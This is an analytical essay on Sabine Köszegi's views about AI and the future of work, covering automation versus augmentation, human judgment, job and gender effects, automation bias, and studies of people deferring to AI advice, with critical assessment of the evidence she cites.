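# Sabine Köszegi on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

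## Who is Sabine Köszegi, and how does she approach AI at work?

Sabine Theresia Köszegi (Koeszegi in her English publications) is professor of labour science and organization at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, and a long-standing adviser on artificial intelligence to Austrian and European authorities. She has held the chair since January 2009, according to the short CV in *Arbeit 4.0* (2018), her talk at the University of Bern. In August 2017 she became chair of the eight-member Austrian Council on Robotics and AI, which, according to Arbeit&Wirtschaft's *Echt, jetzt?* (2023), advised the infrastructure ministry, companies, unions and works councils. In May 2018 she joined the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up that year, and contributed to its ethics guidelines of April 2019. Since 2021 she has also been a visiting fellow at Bruegel, a Brussels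 think tank, where she works on gender and the future of work, according to her TU Wien staff page, *Sabine Theresia Köszegi*. The last slide of her 2026 talk *Der überflüssige Mensch?* ("The superfluous human?") lists her current advisory posts as chair of the Austrian UNESCO advisory board on the ethics of AI, member of the federal government's AI advisory board, and member of the City of Vienna's pool of AI advisers.

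Her fullest statement on AI at work is a 2023 review chapter in Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues' textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism*. In it, she draws design advice from existing case studies and experiments, most of them other people's. Her own research, much of it with colleagues, deals with trust in robots, automated personal assistants and robots in care work. She speaks most plainly in interviews, such as one with Arbeit&Wirtschaft, a magazine published by Austria's Chamber of Labour and trade union federation.

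The rest is slides from talks to audiences as different as trade unionists and hospital managers. The slides contain headlines and often other people's charts, but not what she said aloud, including any hedges. Where the chapter and a slide cover the same point, the chapter is the better guide to what she thinks. But she finished the chapter in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and only the slides show how her view has changed since.

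### What she asked before generative AI

Köszegi gave the Bern talk in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. She asked whether workers are in a race against the machine, whether the labour market is turning into a gig economy, and what happens to individuals who can work anytime and anywhere.

She was fairly calm about the race. She showed the Luddites, the English workers who smashed looms in the early nineteenth century, and alarming forecasts from the United States a few years earlier. She then concluded that machines would not fully replace human work in the foreseeable future. She expected a "hybrid" division of labour between people, robots and algorithms, though nobody could say how quickly it would arrive.

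Her material on gig work and smartphones was mostly about control. Platform work can let people choose when, where and for whom they work, but a Gallup report she cited found high flexibility and autonomy only among independent platform workers. Drivers, couriers and others who got their jobs from the platform depended on it for their hours and the organization of their work, even though they counted as self-employed.

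Her smartphone data came from a 2018 research project with about 150 participants, who used their phones for an average of 149 minutes a day. The 35 heaviest users averaged 237 minutes. They showed more boredom and less absorption in their work on working days, and more stress on days off. This is thin evidence that phones caused the harm, since bored people also reach for their phones, and the heaviest users were on average more than eleven years younger than the lightest. Köszegi discussed the findings alongside the "autonomy paradox" described by Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, in which employees freely start using mobile devices for work but collectively end up less free. Their replies get faster, colleagues come to expect fast replies, and constant availability becomes an unspoken rule for everyone.

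She did not discuss generative AI in the talk, but she already raised the worry that runs through her later work and used the same method. Near the end, she compared three ways of looking at the future of work. She argued that a technology-centred view assesses what machines could do but neglects how people would put them to use, and that a human-centred view tends to hold back innovation. She contrasted both with a socio-technical view, which considers labour costs, regulation, power and the work itself, including whether workers accept the technology. By 2026 she was calling for "human-centred" design, so at least her vocabulary had changed.

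### Two stories about machines

The 2023 chapter opens with two stories about AI. In the older one, which Köszegi takes from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *Race Against the Machine*, AI replaces more and more workers. In the newer one, which spread with tools like ChatGPT, AI frees people from routine and lets them do things they could not do alone. She thought it was too early to say which would come true.

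In her talks, she traces the first story to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In this story, machines learn to imitate human thinking, and algorithms trained on large amounts of data replace inefficient, error-prone people in decisions and tasks. She traces the second to the American computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider. In that one, machines take over what people find hard, which improves decisions and leaves people more room for creative and meaningful work. Addressing hospital managers in *Vom Verlust der Intelligenz durch KI*, Köszegi (2026) labelled the first story "automation" and the second "empowerment".

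Turing's 1950 test has less to do with replacing human workers than the slides suggest. Hutmacher and Wendt (2026), in *Von Menschen und Maschinen*, describe it as checking whether a machine can imitate human conversation so well that a person cannot tell which of the two is talking. It is a test of imitation and includes no recommendation to give the machine the person's job. Köszegi added the part about inefficient, error-prone humans.

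The link to Licklider is firmer, since he wrote of "man-computer symbiosis". Stockman, in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, finds a similar view in Douglas Engelbart's work on augmenting human intelligence. Sixty years later, *Can AI Make Your Job More Interesting?* (2020), an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, described Licklider's vision as still largely unfulfilled.

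Köszegi sympathizes with Licklider, but she treats the symbiosis story as something to test. In a podcast interview that TU Wien reported, she said that technology should help people do their work better and leave them more time for what they enjoy, and should not replace them. But in the hospital talk she warned that interest groups use both stories to justify their own plans for AI, and that both rest on premises that are often false.

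Her first thesis in *Der überflüssige Mensch?* is that how, and how much, AI affects work depends on which story prevails. Taken literally, this is too strong. It also goes further than her argument in Bern that the pace of change depends on technical feasibility, cost, regulation and foreign competition. The chapter has a more careful version of the thesis, that the design of AI systems determines the effect. On that reading, stories matter because they influence what engineers build and what managers buy. This is also what she means when she insists that technology is not fate.

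### The terms, at one loan desk

A bank's loan desk can illustrate all of the few terms needed to explain Köszegi's argument. It is close to an example she gave to Arbeit&Wirtschaft.

Automation means that a machine takes over a task that a person did. For example, a clerk used to key in each loan payment, and now software does it. Augmentation means that a machine helps with a task that stays with the person. For example, software reads a loan applicant's payslips and flags a missing month, but the loan officer still decides whether to approve the loan.

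Suppose the bank goes further and trains a program on past customers' records, including whether they repaid, to produce a forecast for each new applicant. This is an automated decision system. Köszegi's definition, borrowed from a 2020 AlgorithmWatch report, covers more than the program. It includes the decision model (what the bank means by "creditworthy"), the algorithm that turns this model into code, the data, and the setting in which the system is used. Here, the setting would include whether the loan officer sees a score or only a yes or no, and how many minutes she has for each file. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, written for trade unionists, Koeszegi (2023) added the condition that algorithms replace human judgment wholly or in part.

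The designers of such a system have to decide which facts about an applicant matter, what the program should optimize, and how the bank will measure success. In the same talk, Koeszegi argued that the phrase "artificial intelligence" hides these choices, through which designers build cultural, social and political values into the system. A bank that wants the fewest possible defaults will get a different program from one that wants to lend to as many sound customers as it can.

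She therefore studies AI as part of a socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people, roles and rules around it. A forecasting program that works well in a branch where officers have time to question it can work badly in one where they don't.

For Köszegi, the crucial point whenever an organization brings in an AI system is agency (*Handlungsmacht*), the power to make and change a decision. She told Arbeit&Wirtschaft that it should always lie with a human being. She illustrates the problem with two diagrams. In the ideal, the AI supports the employee, who deals with the client and keeps agency. In practice, she argues, the AI decides and the employee carries messages between it and the client. A loan officer could have the same screen and the same formal right to overrule the AI's forecast in either arrangement. If she never uses that right, the bank has automated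 her decision, even though it describes the software as support.

### Why tasks and roles, and not a count of jobs

That example also explains her choice of subject. The bank employs one loan officer both before and after it introduces the program, so a count of jobs would show no change. Yet the officer may have gone from judging people to passing on the program's results, and she may still have to answer for those results.

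In her union talk, Köszegi separated employment effects (jobs lost and created) from changes within jobs (who does which task, which skills people need or lose, and who keeps control and responsibility). She discusses both and offers forecasts about employment, but in her 2023 textbook chapter she covers changes within jobs and leaves the question of which tasks and jobs AI could replace to other contributors. A practical reason to focus on changes within jobs is that AI affects almost every job without necessarily abolishing it. Köszegi told Arbeit&Wirtschaft that hardly any job is free of well-structured, plannable, recurring tasks. Machines have long taken over manual tasks of this kind, and with AI they can take over cognitive ones too.

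The approach is limited because it assumes that a person still does part of the work. The chapter concentrates on work in which people and machines share agency, and Köszegi expected such mixed settings to become more common. But if a bank automates the whole process from application to payout, no human role is left to study, and the number of jobs becomes the more informative figure.

### What she means by judgment

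Köszegi bases much of her case for keeping people in charge on an account of human judgment from *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023), a conceptual paper on judgment and automated decisions. *Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to act well in a particular case given everything relevant that one can know about it. Köszegi lists six elements rather than the seven in the paper's title.

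The first is not knowing. A good loan officer realizes that the file may leave out what matters, and asks where the problem really begins and what is at stake. The next is emotion. Unease alerts her that something deserves a second look and motivates her to act. When she perceives the applicant, she interprets what she sees as she sees it, rather than only collecting data. She also draws on lived experience, the professional knowledge gained from years in the job, and on intuition, which Köszegi understands as unconscious pattern recognition built up from that experience. Finally, she knows when a rule applies. The bank may require twelve months of steady income, but she can tell that the rule wasn't meant for a ski instructor with ten good winters.

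Köszegi contrasts this with three limits of automated decision systems. They rely on known data, cannot change the ultimate goals programmed into them, and take no part in the sense-making and emotion that decisions about people require. She grants that they find patterns in amounts of data no person could read, so she thinks the combination is promising in principle.

Her bank example illustrates the first limit. A program may find that customers who withdraw their wages within two or three days of payday often fail to repay. Some of these customers gamble, but the program uses only the correlation, so it will mark down anyone who withdraws wages that quickly. A bank officer, by contrast, can ask the customer where the money goes.

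In *Der Mensch als Cyborg?*, an undated set of slides, Köszegi used John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese symbols, and his answers satisfy readers outside the room although he understands none of them. She argued that thinking, understanding, evaluating and feeling belong to humans, and calculating and simulating to machines. For the hospital managers, she compared the human process, which runs from the senses through memory, emotion and reflection to a judgment that takes account of values and context, with a language model's, which runs from text input through pattern recognition and statistical inference to probable text. She warned of an illusion of knowledge, in which people accept an answer because it seems plausible instead of checking it.

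If judgment by definition includes emotion and lived experience, then a program without them cannot exercise judgment, and no experiment is needed to show it. But the bank wants to know whether loans go to the right people, and a system could do better at that without phronesis. The limits also describe a credit-scoring program well, but they are less accurate for a language model that can discuss with the officer what the goal ought to be. Köszegi wrote in 2023 that AI alone could not perform tasks requiring analytical problem-solving, but AI systems have since done so.

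The researchers she relies on are more guarded. Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues wrote in a later chapter, *Human judgment in the age of automated decision-making systems*, of capacities that AI does not "(yet)" possess, and pointed out that human judgment can be as opaque as an algorithm. Koutsikouri told Ekstrand, who writes for the University of Gothenburg, that people put more effort into explaining algorithms than into explaining human judgment, and that the mind often remains a "black box". A loan officer who rejects an applicant on a feeling may be unable to explain it, leaving the applicant with no more grounds for appeal than if a program had refused the loan.

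## Which jobs and workers does she expect AI to change?

Köszegi expects AI to change every job and eliminate a small share of them. Since at least October 2021, when she spoke on Nurski and Porcaro's podcast *Is tech redefining the workplace for women?*, she has expected every job to change. On the podcast, according to TU Wien's *How new tech is changing the world of work*, she sorted activities into those that only humans can do, those that humans and machines can share, and those that machines can do alone.

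Köszegi has become more pessimistic about job losses. In 2023, Arbeit&Wirtschaft asked her whether people were right to fear for their jobs, and she answered "Jein", German for yes and no. She expected routine office work to go first, including bank transfers, bookkeeping, standard tax advice, data entry and typical secretarial tasks. But she thought the total number of jobs might not fall, and she did not expect mass unemployment. In her union talk that year, she cited a 2017 McKinsey estimate that machines could do everything in fewer than 5% of occupations, but at least 30% of the activities in about 60% of occupations.

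In July 2025 she gave an interview to Austria's public employment service, the AMS, published as *Aber die positive Botschaft ist* (2025). She still listed simple, routine cognitive tasks first, such as writing emails and researching online. But she now cited studies suggesting that AI could automate a third of working hours, though she doubted this would happen within five to ten years. Another study, which she did not name, estimated that AI could automate 5 to 10% of all jobs in the next few years. She was not sure that enough new jobs would appear to replace them.

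The same technology could automate a third of all working hours and eliminate a tenth of all jobs, though the first figure sounds far worse. If an office has three clerks who each spend a third of the week on work that software can now do, the employer can keep all three and give them more time for each case, or let one go and divide the remaining work between the other two. Estimating job losses from automatable hours therefore requires guessing what employers will do.

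### What happens to the time AI saves

Köszegi guesses that employers will fill the time AI saves with more work. In the AMS interview, she doubted the promise, which she traces to Licklider, that AI would free people for creative tasks. She expected people to take on more tasks in less time, which labour researchers call work intensification.

Köszegi gives the example of a nurse who spends four hours of a ten-hour shift on documentation. If AI wrote the records, the nurse might need only one hour to check and complete them. That would leave nine hours for patients instead of six, so the same number of patients could each get 50% more time.

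The hospital could also keep care at 60 minutes per patient and assign the nurse more patients. If checking six records takes an hour, each patient takes 70 minutes, including ten minutes of checking. The nurse could then take eight patients and have 40 minutes left.

Köszegi thinks this second outcome is more likely because nurses are scarce. With eight patients, the nurse would spend 80 minutes on records instead of four hours. Köszegi also points out that documentation gives nurses a chance to sit down, reflect and recover from the emotional demands of the job.

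But the nurse loses that rest in the better outcome too. With six patients at 90 minutes each, the nurse spends nine hours on direct care, up from six. So the outcome Köszegi prefers could also exhaust nurses, unless the hospital sets aside part of the saved time for rest. Fridolin Herkommer of Vienna's Chamber of Labour made a similar point in the same 2023 issue of Arbeit&Wirtschaft. He argued that once routine tasks go, only the strenuous ones remain, and people cannot keep that up for 40 hours a week.

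Later in the AMS interview, Köszegi said that care and education, unlike various other sectors, cannot gain from automation through AI. Taken literally, this contradicts her own example, since going from six patients to eight is a gain of a third. She may have meant that machines cannot take over care itself, so the sector will still need many people. That would fit her next question, about how society could move the gains from other sectors into care and education, starting with decent wages.

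Three hours out of ten is also far more than workers have reported saving. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, in which chatbot users estimated they saved about 2.8% of their working hours. That would be 17 minutes of the nurse's shift. Köszegi's three hours are an assumption, and she cites no measurement for them. The Danish average doesn't refute her, though, because today's systems are much better and software built for medical records may save more time than a general chatbot.

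A recent survey seems to contradict Köszegi on work intensification, but its participants answered on behalf of companies that already used AI. The German labour-science institute ifaa ran it for the European Employers' Institute, with 2,632 participants across the EU. In ifaa's *Neue AI@Work Umfrageergebnisse zeigen* (23 November 2026), 43% of respondents reported lower work pressure for employees and 35% reported relief in daily work. These questions covered only the application that had benefited each company most, and even then fewer than half reported lower pressure. A manager may also report relief because there is less paperwork, while the nurse is more tired than before. I would put more weight on a survey that asked nurses before and after AI was introduced.

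### Why she expects women to lose more

Köszegi expects automation to harm women more than men. Gomez-Herrera and Koeszegi (2022), in *A gender perspective on artificial intelligence and jobs*, concluded that AI would "somewhat" worsen gender inequality in labour markets. They described a vicious circle, which Köszegi also presented in her 2025 slides, *Teufelskreis der digitalen Chancenungleichheit* ("Vicious circle of unequal digital opportunity").

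The circle starts with unpaid work at home. Women in Europe do 2.4 times more of it than men by the figure she gave in 2023, or 2.6 times by the one on the 2025 slides. This leaves them less time to build careers, and their children learn which work is expected of women and which of men. Girls lack confidence despite doing well, and few women train for technical jobs. Women therefore do more of the routine work that machines take over, while the better new jobs tend to go to men. In the 2021 podcast she gave the example of health care, where more men move in as the work becomes more technical, and women end up in lower-paid work that relies on social skills.

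She bases her claim about routine work on *Is Technology Widening the Gender Gap?* (Brussevich, Dabla-Norris and Khalid, 2019), a paper by three economists at the International Monetary Fund. The economists used a survey of adults in 30 countries to build an index of how routine each person's work is. Repetitive tasks with little freedom or learning raise the score, while analysis, negotiation and heavy physical work lower it. Women's average score was 13% higher than men's (0.52 compared with 0.46).

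Koeszegi showed the union these scores as the percentage of routine tasks in a job, but a score of 0.52 doesn't mean that 52% of someone's tasks are routine. She was still right about the direction of the gap, which appeared in every occupational group.

Brussevich and colleagues found a smaller gap in job risk. They estimated that 11% of women and 9% of men had at least a 70% chance of losing their jobs to automation within two decades. In Japan, women were three times as likely as men to be in this high-risk group, while in Sweden and Finland men faced the greater risk. In *Job automation, use of new technologies and transformation of the labour market*, the EU's gender equality institute (EIGE) reports one of the clearer gaps in Austria and little or no difference in France or Germany. Köszegi's warning therefore fits her own country, Austria, better than it fits those two.

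She could have made a stronger case from the same IMF paper. It repeats the calculation with an index of how well machine learning suits the tasks in each occupation, and finds 27% of women and only 7% of men at high risk. This index is closer to today's AI than the routine score is. The result also fits her expectation that office work will be automated first, since 20% of the women in the sample had clerical jobs and only 8% of the men did. Still, the index is based on people's ratings of tasks and doesn't measure job losses.

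Her evidence on pay is weaker. In the union slides, she cites a European study as finding that a 10% increase in "KI-Automatisierung" (AI automation) widens the gender pay gap by 1.8%. In the 2025 slides, she states outright that AI automation increases pay inequality, citing the same study.

That study, *Robots and the Gender Pay Gap in Europe* (Aksoy, Özcan and Philipp, 2020), is about industrial robots. It uses earnings data from 2006 to 2014 for 20 countries, not including Austria. The data cover manufacturing and a few other industries but leave out most services, and so most of the office work that Köszegi expects AI to change.

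The effect is also small. "Robotization" here means the increase in robots per 10,000 workers over four years. It averaged 9.6, so a 10% increase in robotization is about one additional robot per 10,000 workers. The pay gap in the sample averaged 11%, and a 1.8% increase takes it to about 11.2%. If the median man earned €2,000 a month, the gap between him and the median woman would grow by €4.

To estimate the causal effect, the authors used the share of each industry's 1980 working hours spent on jobs that robots could later do. The 1.8% estimate comes from this method and is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The plain correlation implies an increase of about 0.35%.

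Pay rose for both sexes, but more for men, especially in medium- and high-skilled jobs. Most of the effect came from countries where inequality was already high, and Aksoy and colleagues found no significant change where it had been low. They also cite earlier studies that found the spread of computers narrowed the pay gap. AI in offices may be more like computers than welding robots, so the study doesn't support the wording on her slides.

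### Beginners who gain and beginners nobody hires

In her 2026 talk *Der überflüssige Mensch?*, Köszegi showed two American studies that seem to disagree about beginners. The first, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. Her chart compares the number of problems solved per hour by agents who never had the assistant, those who got it after four months, and those who had it from the start.

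Newer and less-skilled agents gained the most and the most skilled gained little, according to the summary in *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The less-skilled agents also began to write more like the skilled ones, which suggests the assistant passed on what the best agents did. This supports the hope Köszegi expressed in the AMS interview that AI could have a democratising effect, for example by opening up jobs to people with language barriers.

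The gains may not carry over to every workplace. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, AI improved how agents interacted with customers but not how well they resolved problems. It also disrupted the work of top performers.

The second study in her talk, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It looks at workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do. Since generative AI became widespread, their employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after the authors accounted for shocks to individual firms. More experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. A November 2025 version of the paper put the fall at 16% and found it mainly where AI automates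 work rather than augments it.

Both results can be true, because the first study measures how much employed people get done and the second counts how many people have jobs. Suppose ten beginners each solve two problems an hour, 20 in total. With an AI assistant, each solves two and a half, so eight can do the same work. If customers bring no more problems, the company can leave two posts empty. The eight beginners would be more productive, and payroll data would show two fewer young workers. The support study also found that fewer agents quit, which leaves fewer openings for newcomers.

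It is uncertain how much of the 13% decline AI caused. In a 2026 revision of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the pattern weakens when they control for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI. The declines were also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive rather than causal. Köszegi's slide includes none of these caveats, though she may have mentioned them aloud.

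Köszegi also noted on the slide that employers adjusted the number of jobs more than pay. A fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations doesn't contradict her 2023 forecast, because it isn't mass unemployment. But it makes her later doubt about replacement jobs more pressing for people looking for a first job.

### The tasks she thought AI could not do alone

In her 2023 chapter, Köszegi wrote that people would still be necessary because AI alone could not perform tasks that require skills such as analytical problem-solving, critical thinking and judgment, creativity, empathy and leadership. Her inclusion of analytical problem-solving is out of date, because AI systems now solve analytical problems on their own.

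It is harder to tell whether AI can do work that takes judgment. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites a 2025 study of legal practice in which two AI tools, one of them a reasoning model, improved the overall quality of work on most of the tasks tested. Legal work takes critical judgment, but people did these tasks with AI's help, so the result doesn't show that AI could do them alone.

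The order in which she expected AI to affect jobs is also uncertain. She expected routine cognitive work to go first. Few people would call software development routine, but Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used software developers in their January slides to illustrate the fall in employment among young workers.

She could still be right about the tasks within that job. Programming has routine parts, and *From Model Design to Organizational Design* describes a case where engineers using AI spent less effort on boilerplate code and more on higher-level design. If beginners used to write much of the boilerplate, companies would have less reason to hire them.

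In the July 2025 AMS interview, Köszegi expected demand for analytical and critical thinking and for creativity to grow, and she called checking the quality of AI-written texts one of the big challenges. This is a better reason for valuing the skills on her list than she had before, because it holds even if AI can do the task, as long as AI sometimes makes mistakes that somebody has to notice.

However, neither version of the argument covers how many people employers will need. Employers rarely need AI to work without people. If one experienced person using AI can do what used to take a team, the employer still needs that person but may not need the rest of the team.

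## What happens to people who make decisions with AI?

Köszegi uses a sketch from the British comedy show *Little Britain* to illustrate how people shift from making decisions to passing on a machine's. A mother brings her five-year-old daughter to a hospital to have her tonsils out. The receptionist types in the girl's details and announces that she is scheduled for hip surgery. Each time the mother objects, the receptionist types some more and answers, "The computer says no!"

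Koeszegi, Zafari and Grabler (2024) took the title of their handbook chapter, *The computer says no*, from this sketch. They warn that workers who share decisions with an automated system may trust it too much and lose autonomy and self-efficacy, the belief that they can do a task well, and that it may become unclear who is accountable. Eight years earlier, Swedish researchers had used the same line as the title of the case study that Köszegi uses as her main real-life example.

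### From decider to go-between

In *The Computer Says No!*, Wihlborg, Larsson and Hedström (2016) studied a Swedish government agency that used an automated system to assess who was eligible for benefits. Staff had previously read the applications and made the decisions themselves. Now the system proposed a decision, and staff told the researchers that there could be no room for doubt about it, because the system had considered all the information entered. They rated its competence highly and their own lower. Someone who believes this has no reason to check its decisions. The staff came to see themselves as mediators between the system and the applicant, people who "just keep the system running", though they were still formally responsible for the final decision.

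But a system can use everything entered and still be wrong if the form leaves out what matters.

People can show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 2019 study by Wouters and colleagues, which Köszegi cites, a display with face recognition estimated people's age, mood and personality. Some people whose results were wrong began to doubt their own view of themselves. One explained that "computers are better than humans at making those kinds of conclusions".

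But Köszegi's 2023 chapter also cites research pointing the other way. Experts rely on algorithms less than laypeople do, and people become more reluctant to rely on them as the stakes rise. In a Danish experiment, laypeople sorted waste with an AI that classified each item and showed how confident it was. Participants who thought they were good at sorting used the AI to confirm their own decisions, and ignored it when it disagreed unless they were very unsure. Those who thought less of their skills treated it as a guide or even an oracle. (The chapter describes the participants with AI support as both underconfident and overconfident, so it is no help on how AI affected their confidence.)

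Technology's influence also depends on the workplace. In *Digital Discretion*, Ranerup contrasts the Swedish case with a Norwegian court, where Busch found in 2017 that technology did not unduly influence officials' discretion, partly because the cases were complex and the caseworkers were skilled advocates. The Swedish study shows that staff can become go-betweens, but not that they usually do. It also relies on what staff said about their work, so it can't show whether applicants got worse decisions than before.

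### Three ironies of automation

Köszegi takes three more problems from "Ironies of automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. The first is that organizations automate the tasks that are easy to automate, rather than the stressful, unhealthy or monotonous ones that people most need to stop doing. For example, a hospital can buy software to do nurses' paperwork while the nurses still lift patients as before.

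The second is deskilling. People lose skills they no longer use, and beginners never acquire them. Workers who aren't told whether their decisions were right also lose track of how well they decide, and may become complacent or start to distrust the system without cause.

The third is that people have to supervise systems they cannot understand. Köszegi's example is fingerprint identification, where software proposes the most likely match and an examiner makes the final decision. Some examiners could not explain how the decision was made. If the match is wrong, the examiner takes the blame for a false accusation, though the software is partly at fault.

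Deskilling makes the supervision problem worse. A loan officer who has followed the program's forecasts for five years has had little practice at judging applicants, yet the bank relies on her to notice when the program goes wrong. Her lack of practice matters much less if the program's mistakes are ones that even a practised officer would have missed.

Automation can also demand new skills. Köszegi cites the switch from manual to electronic vote counting, which made fewer counting errors possible but turned a simple routine into a cybersecurity problem, with a new kind of error for election officials to worry about.

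### Feeling in control of a robot

In February 2020, Köszegi and Setareh Zafari tested one part of this account by showing people in Austria one of two videos in which a person and a robot arm assemble a kitchen mixer. They asked viewers to imagine themselves in that person's place. In one video, the person decided the order of the steps and the robot followed commands. In the other, the robot decided the order and told the person what to do, and the person could only veto its decisions. The final sample was 92 people.

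Viewers rated the bossier robot about half a point less favourably on a scale from 1 to 8. The two groups did not differ significantly on three other measures of negative attitudes. But among viewers who felt they had little control, those who saw the robot as more autonomous also had more negative attitudes towards robots. Köszegi concludes in her chapter that people are comfortable with proactive, autonomous systems as long as they feel in control.

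The experiment supports a weaker claim than that. Participants watched a video instead of working with the robot, and the researchers measured their attitudes without testing whether anyone would accept such a robot at work. The researchers also varied the robot's autonomy but only measured participants' feeling of control, so some other difference between participants could explain part of the pattern.

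Köszegi's argument faces a further difficulty, because workers can feel in control without having agency. The loan officer who never overrules the program may feel in control simply because she could overrule it. A design that makes workers comfortable could therefore hide the shift that Köszegi is worried about.

### When each person improves and the group gets worse

Köszegi's chapter also covers how AI advice can harm a group in a way that no single worker would notice. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", the things people know that the AI does not. People who received the advice became more accurate, but their answers became more alike and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups with AI were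 far less effective than groups without it.

A made-up example shows how a program can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose eleven loan officers each judge 70% of applicants correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote among them is right about 92% of the time, because six or more officers are rarely wrong about the same applicant. If they all always follow a program that is right 80% of the time, each officer becomes more accurate. But they now all make the same mistakes, so the vote is also right only 80% of the time.

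Real colleagues have often had the same training and share some blind spots, so they start below 92% and have less to lose. Most banks also don't put loans to a vote. When one officer decides alone, the applicant depends on her individual accuracy, which the program has improved. The loss matters where organizations pool judgments, as in a hiring panel or a medical second opinion. Even there it isn't inevitable, since Fügener and colleagues found that personalizing the AI's advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

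### Seven trick questions

By 2026, Köszegi had a stronger term for uncritical reliance on AI, "surrender". *Der überflüssige Mensch?* asks whether people are offloading their thinking or surrendering it, a distinction taken from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Offloading means deliberately delegating part of a task, as with a calculator, and still thinking about the rest, while surrendering means adopting the AI's answer without thinking it through.

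Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each person had seven puzzles to solve, all with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Participants with access to AI could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 80% of the time.

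People with access to the AI were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. This is compatible with Köszegi's expectation that AI makes workers less sure of themselves, because Shaw and Nave asked about confidence in the answers, while self-efficacy is confidence in one's own ability. The Swedish officials were very sure of their decisions because they gave the system the credit.

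Shaw and Nave probably overstate how many people surrendered. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the AI when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count every such case as surrender. But the AI's wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, and participants without AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who thought hard, arrived at ten cents and then saw ChatGPT give the same answer made a mistake without surrendering to the AI. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the damage.

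Köszegi's slide on the experiments is accurate but gloomy. It states that neither incentives nor feedback eliminated the effect, and that time pressure made performance even worse. In the third experiment, however, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed good advice slightly more often, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

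A 30-second time limit reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points even on a puzzle for which nobody had AI. When the AI was right, people who used it regularly still solved 71% of puzzles under the limit, compared with 33% for participants without AI.

### Is it a mistake to follow an AI that is usually right?

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is statistically better can be the best thing to do. Their own numbers allow a rough calculation of when it pays. Let *p* be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. People with access then solve 71% of the puzzles in that share and 31.5% of the rest:

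accuracy with access = 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This equals the 45.8% that people managed alone when *p* is about 0.36. So access to the AI helped on average as long as the AI was right more than 36% of the time, assuming that people would have used it the same way whatever its accuracy. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles. They would have solved 95% if they had copied it every time, so the shortfall would come from not consulting it or from overruling it.

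Köszegi presents similar evidence in her slides *Der Mensch als Cyborg?*, which cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. By her figures, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the results, but better than both people alone and AI alone in only 42%.

These percentages are more awkward for her together than separately. If a pair does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone, the better one must be the AI. So if both figures cover the same set of results, the AI would have done better without the person in about 43% of them (85% minus 42%).

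Köszegi lists too much or too little trust, missing skills and a loss of agency as reasons such teams disappoint. Too much trust can't explain this 43%, because a person who always followed the AI would have done as well as the AI. These people must have departed from its advice, or changed its work, in ways that made the result worse. Too much trust is a more likely explanation for the 15% of results in which people did worse with AI than without it.

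The type of task also matters. Köszegi's slides report clear gains when people used AI to create content. For decisions, they report that teams can do better when their human members judge their own abilities well. That fits the Danish waste sorters, whose view of their own skill determined how they used the AI. But AI systems have improved a great deal since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, which makes it harder for a team to outperform the AI working alone.

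### Does efficiency now cost innovation later?

Köszegi's second thesis in *Der überflüssige Mensch?* is that short-term efficiency gains endanger the long-term ability of individuals, organizations and society to innovate. She argues that current AI systems undermine people's skills over time by giving immediate and complete answers. To assess this, we need to know what people can do after months or years with AI, especially when it is switched off, but most of the studies she cites don't measure that.

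*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, describes a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. It distinguishes tasks that the AI could do well from tasks beyond its "frontier". Within the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. Beyond the frontier, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct.

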